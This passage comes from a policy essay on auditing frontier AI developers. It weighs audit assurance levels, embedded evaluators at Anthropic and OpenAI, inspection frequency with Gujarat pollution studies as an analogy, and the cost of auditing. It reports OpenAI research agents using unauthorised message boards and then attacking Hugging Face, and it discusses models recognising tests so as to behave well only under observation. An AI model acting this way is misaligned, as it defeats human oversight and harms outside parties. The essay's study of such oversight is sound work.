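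Companies could not choose the top two levels today even if they wanted to, because the tools don't exist yet. To rule out a hidden training run, auditors need a record of chip use that the company can't secretly alter. The technology that lets a developer and an assessor run tests without seeing each other's secrets is still at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

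### Grading the examinations of 2026

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of practice when they wrote. The later examinations have no official grades, so the placements here are inferences from the paper's criteria.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 well, because it covered a single model and relied on OpenAI for some of the evidence.

The Frontier Risk Report is harder to place because it had roughly the scope of AAL-2 but evidence closer to AAL-1. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, which is plausible, although METR is judging its own work. The assessment considered whole companies, as AAL-2 requires, but it covered only a month, and much of the evidence about internal monitoring came from the companies' own accounts.

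The embedded assessments that began in the autumn could reach AAL-2. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for that level, and Apollo sees training data and rewards, but only for four claims and with tight limits on whom it can question. METR has broader access at Anthropic, and its open-ended stay resembles AAL-3. But Anthropic withholds the details of its models' architecture, and METR has no tools for ruling out a hidden training run.

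### One visit, yearly visits or constant watching

Evaluators have traditionally examined models just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers the embedded assessments it recommends, but the facts support its argument. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so that model would never have had a pre-release test.

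Outside evaluations have also been irregular. METR lists no evaluations of OpenAI models between November 2025 and June 2026. It also lists none of Anthropic models between April 2025 and September 2026, although it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in that time.

Regular visits would be better. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An assessor who visited once a year, on a date unrelated to these events, would have had a one in six chance of visiting during those two months. The chance would have been one in three with a visit every six months and two in three with a visit every quarter, though the assessor would still have had to look in the right place.

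The attack happened between two of METR's exercises. The assessment window for its report closed on 16 March, and the next exercise covered August to October.

Publication adds to the delay. The Frontier Risk Report came out on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*, about nine weeks after the window closed. A fault that appears at a random time goes unseen for half the interval between visits on average, which is about six months with yearly visits and six and a half weeks with quarterly ones. With quarterly visits, then, the public may wait longer for the report than the assessor waited to see the fault. The company can learn of a fault much sooner. METR found faults in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day.

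Brundage and colleagues sensibly want a different timetable for each part of a company, depending on how fast it changes:

- Governance, safety culture and general security change slowly, so a thorough examination once or twice a year is enough.
- A training run, a release or a serious incident should prompt its own review.
- The behaviour of a model in use, and the settings around it, can change from one day to the next and need automated monitoring.

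There is no agreement on how large a change should make an audit out of date, and a company that updates its products every week would want a high threshold. Yearly audits can also be too infrequent for governance. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in 2026, so an auditor who came once that year would have had to decide which version to judge the company by.

### What more inspections did in Gujarat

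More frequent inspection doesn't always help much. The economists who randomly assigned auditors to factories in Gujarat also ran an experiment there on the state's own inspectors. They randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* says each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The inspectors could not choose which of these plants got the extra visits.

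*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that plants assigned extra random inspections improved their compliance only slightly, although they were inspected more than twice as often as the other 479. The likely reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations using a model fitted to these results, inspections of plants chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random inspections.

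This is a good argument for letting inspectors use their judgement, but the regulator's judgement was far from perfect. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Inspections have worked better elsewhere. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15 per cent on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Plants in industries where cutting pollution is cheap responded more. The study followed plants over time and was not an experiment, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But the result fits the pattern that inspections achieve the most where the problems are serious or easy to fix.

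An AI assessor with limited time should focus on signs of trouble, such as unexplained alerts, exemptions from monitoring, and staff concerns. A few random checks are still worthwhile, because they can reveal problems nobody suspected. Chiodo told Krywko that assessors need ways to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling doesn't help people anticipate new problems. Both can be right, since assessors can use sampling to measure what a model already does and targeted tests to explore what it might do next.

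Who chooses the targets also matters. In Gujarat the regulator chose which plants to visit, whereas AI companies often choose what their assessors examine. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, for example, METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it can't switch to a smaller run that worries it more.

AI assessors, unlike factory inspectors in Gujarat, need a company's invitation, so their coverage of the industry may miss the companies where the danger is greatest. xAI, for example, did badly in the Future of Life Institute's grades and is not one of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report, although METR says xAI has given it access to models.

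### What a second check adds

A second check is worth most when it finds different things from the first. Imagine that a company's systems contain 100 serious faults and that internal review finds 70 of them, leaving 30. If an outside assessor catches half of those, 15 remain. If the outsider sees mostly what insiders chose to show, it might catch only a fifth of them, and 24 would remain. These figures are invented, but they show why the assessor's overall success rate can mislead:

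| The outsider | Faults it finds | Insiders already knew of | New | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks independently | 50 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Sees what insiders show it | 50 | 44 | 6 | 24 |

Both assessors find 50 faults and could write equally impressive reports, but the first finds two and a half times as many faults that the company didn't know about, because it doesn't share the insiders' blind spots.

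Each additional assessor of the second type helps only a little. If three of them each caught a fifth of the remaining faults, about 15 of the 30 would be left (30 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is no better than one independent assessor. This estimate is optimistic, because three people who rely on the same documents tend to miss the same faults.

An extra check can also do harm if others relax because of it. Suppose the internal reviewers expect the outsider to catch their mistakes, and start missing 40 faults instead of 30. An outsider who catches a fifth of those leaves 32, which is more than internal review missed on its own. The better outsider, who catches half, would still improve on internal review alone by leaving only 20. These checks help only if the company fixes what the assessors find.

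Nobody knows the real figures for AI companies, but assessors could estimate them with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same system separately. If the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 15 faults are half of the total, so there are about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered. If the teams think alike, they will find more of the same faults and the estimate will be too low.

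Some blind spots may affect every assessor at once. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised who was testing them, but Steinhardt says this isn't visible in newer ones and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. If a model can recognise any test and behave well during it, a fifth assessor running tests will learn no more than the first. The next assessor would do better to study something else, such as the rewards the model received in training or its record in ordinary use.

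### The cost, and the shortage of assessors

Cost is a minor obstacle for the largest developers. The smallest company that the Illinois law covers has $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2 per cent of that. Even if something like AAL-3 cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent, and the leading developers earn far more.

Skilled people are scarcer. According to Charnock and colleagues, one person spent three weeks on METR's exercise at Anthropic in March. Three people spent six days on the Hugging Face investigation, or less than four weeks of one person's work. The autumn's arrangements are larger. Apollo's six people will put in about two years of work between them, and the work of METR's six people at Anthropic has no end date.

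Embedded assessors are still few compared with the thousands of employees at the companies they assess. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading. Infobae reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to resident examiners supervising banks, but Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, since large banks get whole teams of examiners and have been through decades of examinations. He wants the number of embedded assessors to rise as models become more capable.

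Security firms gain when companies buy more scrutiny, and six people don't need to follow every salesperson's work. But those six do need to follow what the company's AI agents do, and the agents produce far more text than people do. METR could read the records of the Hugging Face attack only by giving most of the work to other agents, which made mistakes.

Anthropic is adding assessors. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. This widens the range of expertise, which matters if Chiodo is right that an audit team can't check a role unless one of its members has matching expertise. But each new organisation with access adds to the security risk.

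Scrutiny also takes up the company's time. Charnock and colleagues accept that assessments may slow or displace other work, and suggest using standard contracts and assigning a dedicated employee to help the assessors. The employees who can best explain a safety problem are often the ones trying to fix it. Assessors and companies also recruit from the same small field, so expanding auditing rapidly could leave companies with fewer people to do safety work.

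An AAL-2 audit takes months, and developers release new models every few months, so requiring one before every release would also cause long delays. A continuous audit of the company, with a short review of each release, would avoid most of the delay. The short review would be shallower, but the assessors would already know the systems and the staff.

### Five positions on what is enough

Voluntary oversight works as long as the company remains willing, and a company is least likely to be willing when it has something to hide. Some people think voluntary checks are enough, including Trump, who wants AI companies to police themselves. These checks have achieved more than their critics might have expected. METR's access at Anthropic is deeper than anything American law requires, and it began within five weeks of Amodei's pledge. But OpenAI made a similar pledge on the same day and has so far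 delivered much less, and nobody can compel xAI to do anything comparable.

Brundage and colleagues' recommendations point towards a second view, that audits should become stricter as AI becomes more capable. This is sensible in principle, because a deep audit of a harmless model would waste the time of scarce experts. But it is hard to decide when a model is capable enough to need a stricter audit. METR could not find a robust figure even for Sol's time horizon. The FRONTIER Act instead uses revenue and spending, which are easier to measure, but it could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build. If AAL-3 takes a year of investment to develop, governments and companies also have to start before they have a model that needs it.

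Charnock and colleagues hold that embedded assessment should be continuous. The attack on Hugging Face took place between METR's two exercises, which is good evidence for their view. The Gujarat inspections suggest that more frequent visits alone will achieve little, but assessors who work in a company all year will probably also learn where to look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that these evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The case for continuous assessment is good, but no findings are available yet from the first long assessments.

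A stronger position is that each release should need a public regulator's approval, as airliners and some medical devices do in the United States. Outside review would then not depend on the company's invitation. But the regulator would need assessors with deep access of their own, or it would depend on the company as the FAA depended on Boeing. Approval at release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so the regulator would have to cover training and internal use too. It would need many more experts than any government now employs for this purpose. Until it has them, giving it the power to suspend a model when an assessor finds serious danger is more realistic than requiring its approval for every release.

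The most pessimistic view is that no audit can suffice for the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues don't go that far, but they accept that a very sceptical person would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and AAL-4 is not yet possible. In the invented example above, one outside check that caught half of the 30 faults would leave 15, which is unacceptable if a single fault could cause a catastrophe. Even if every further check caught half of the remaining faults, it would take five checks in total to get below one fault, and there may not be five assessors with different blind spots. The pessimists are probably right about any system whose good behaviour in tests might be a pretence, because assessors have no reliable way to tell.

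Audits are still useful for such systems. An auditor can report that no one can show the model is safe, which is a good reason not to use it. Auditors can also check whether a company has slowed its AI development, and Krywko notes that Amodei proposed embedded evaluators partly for this purpose. For instance, METR's team at Anthropic could try to confirm that the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The team would need good records of what the model and the company's computers were doing, but it would not have to work out the model's goals.
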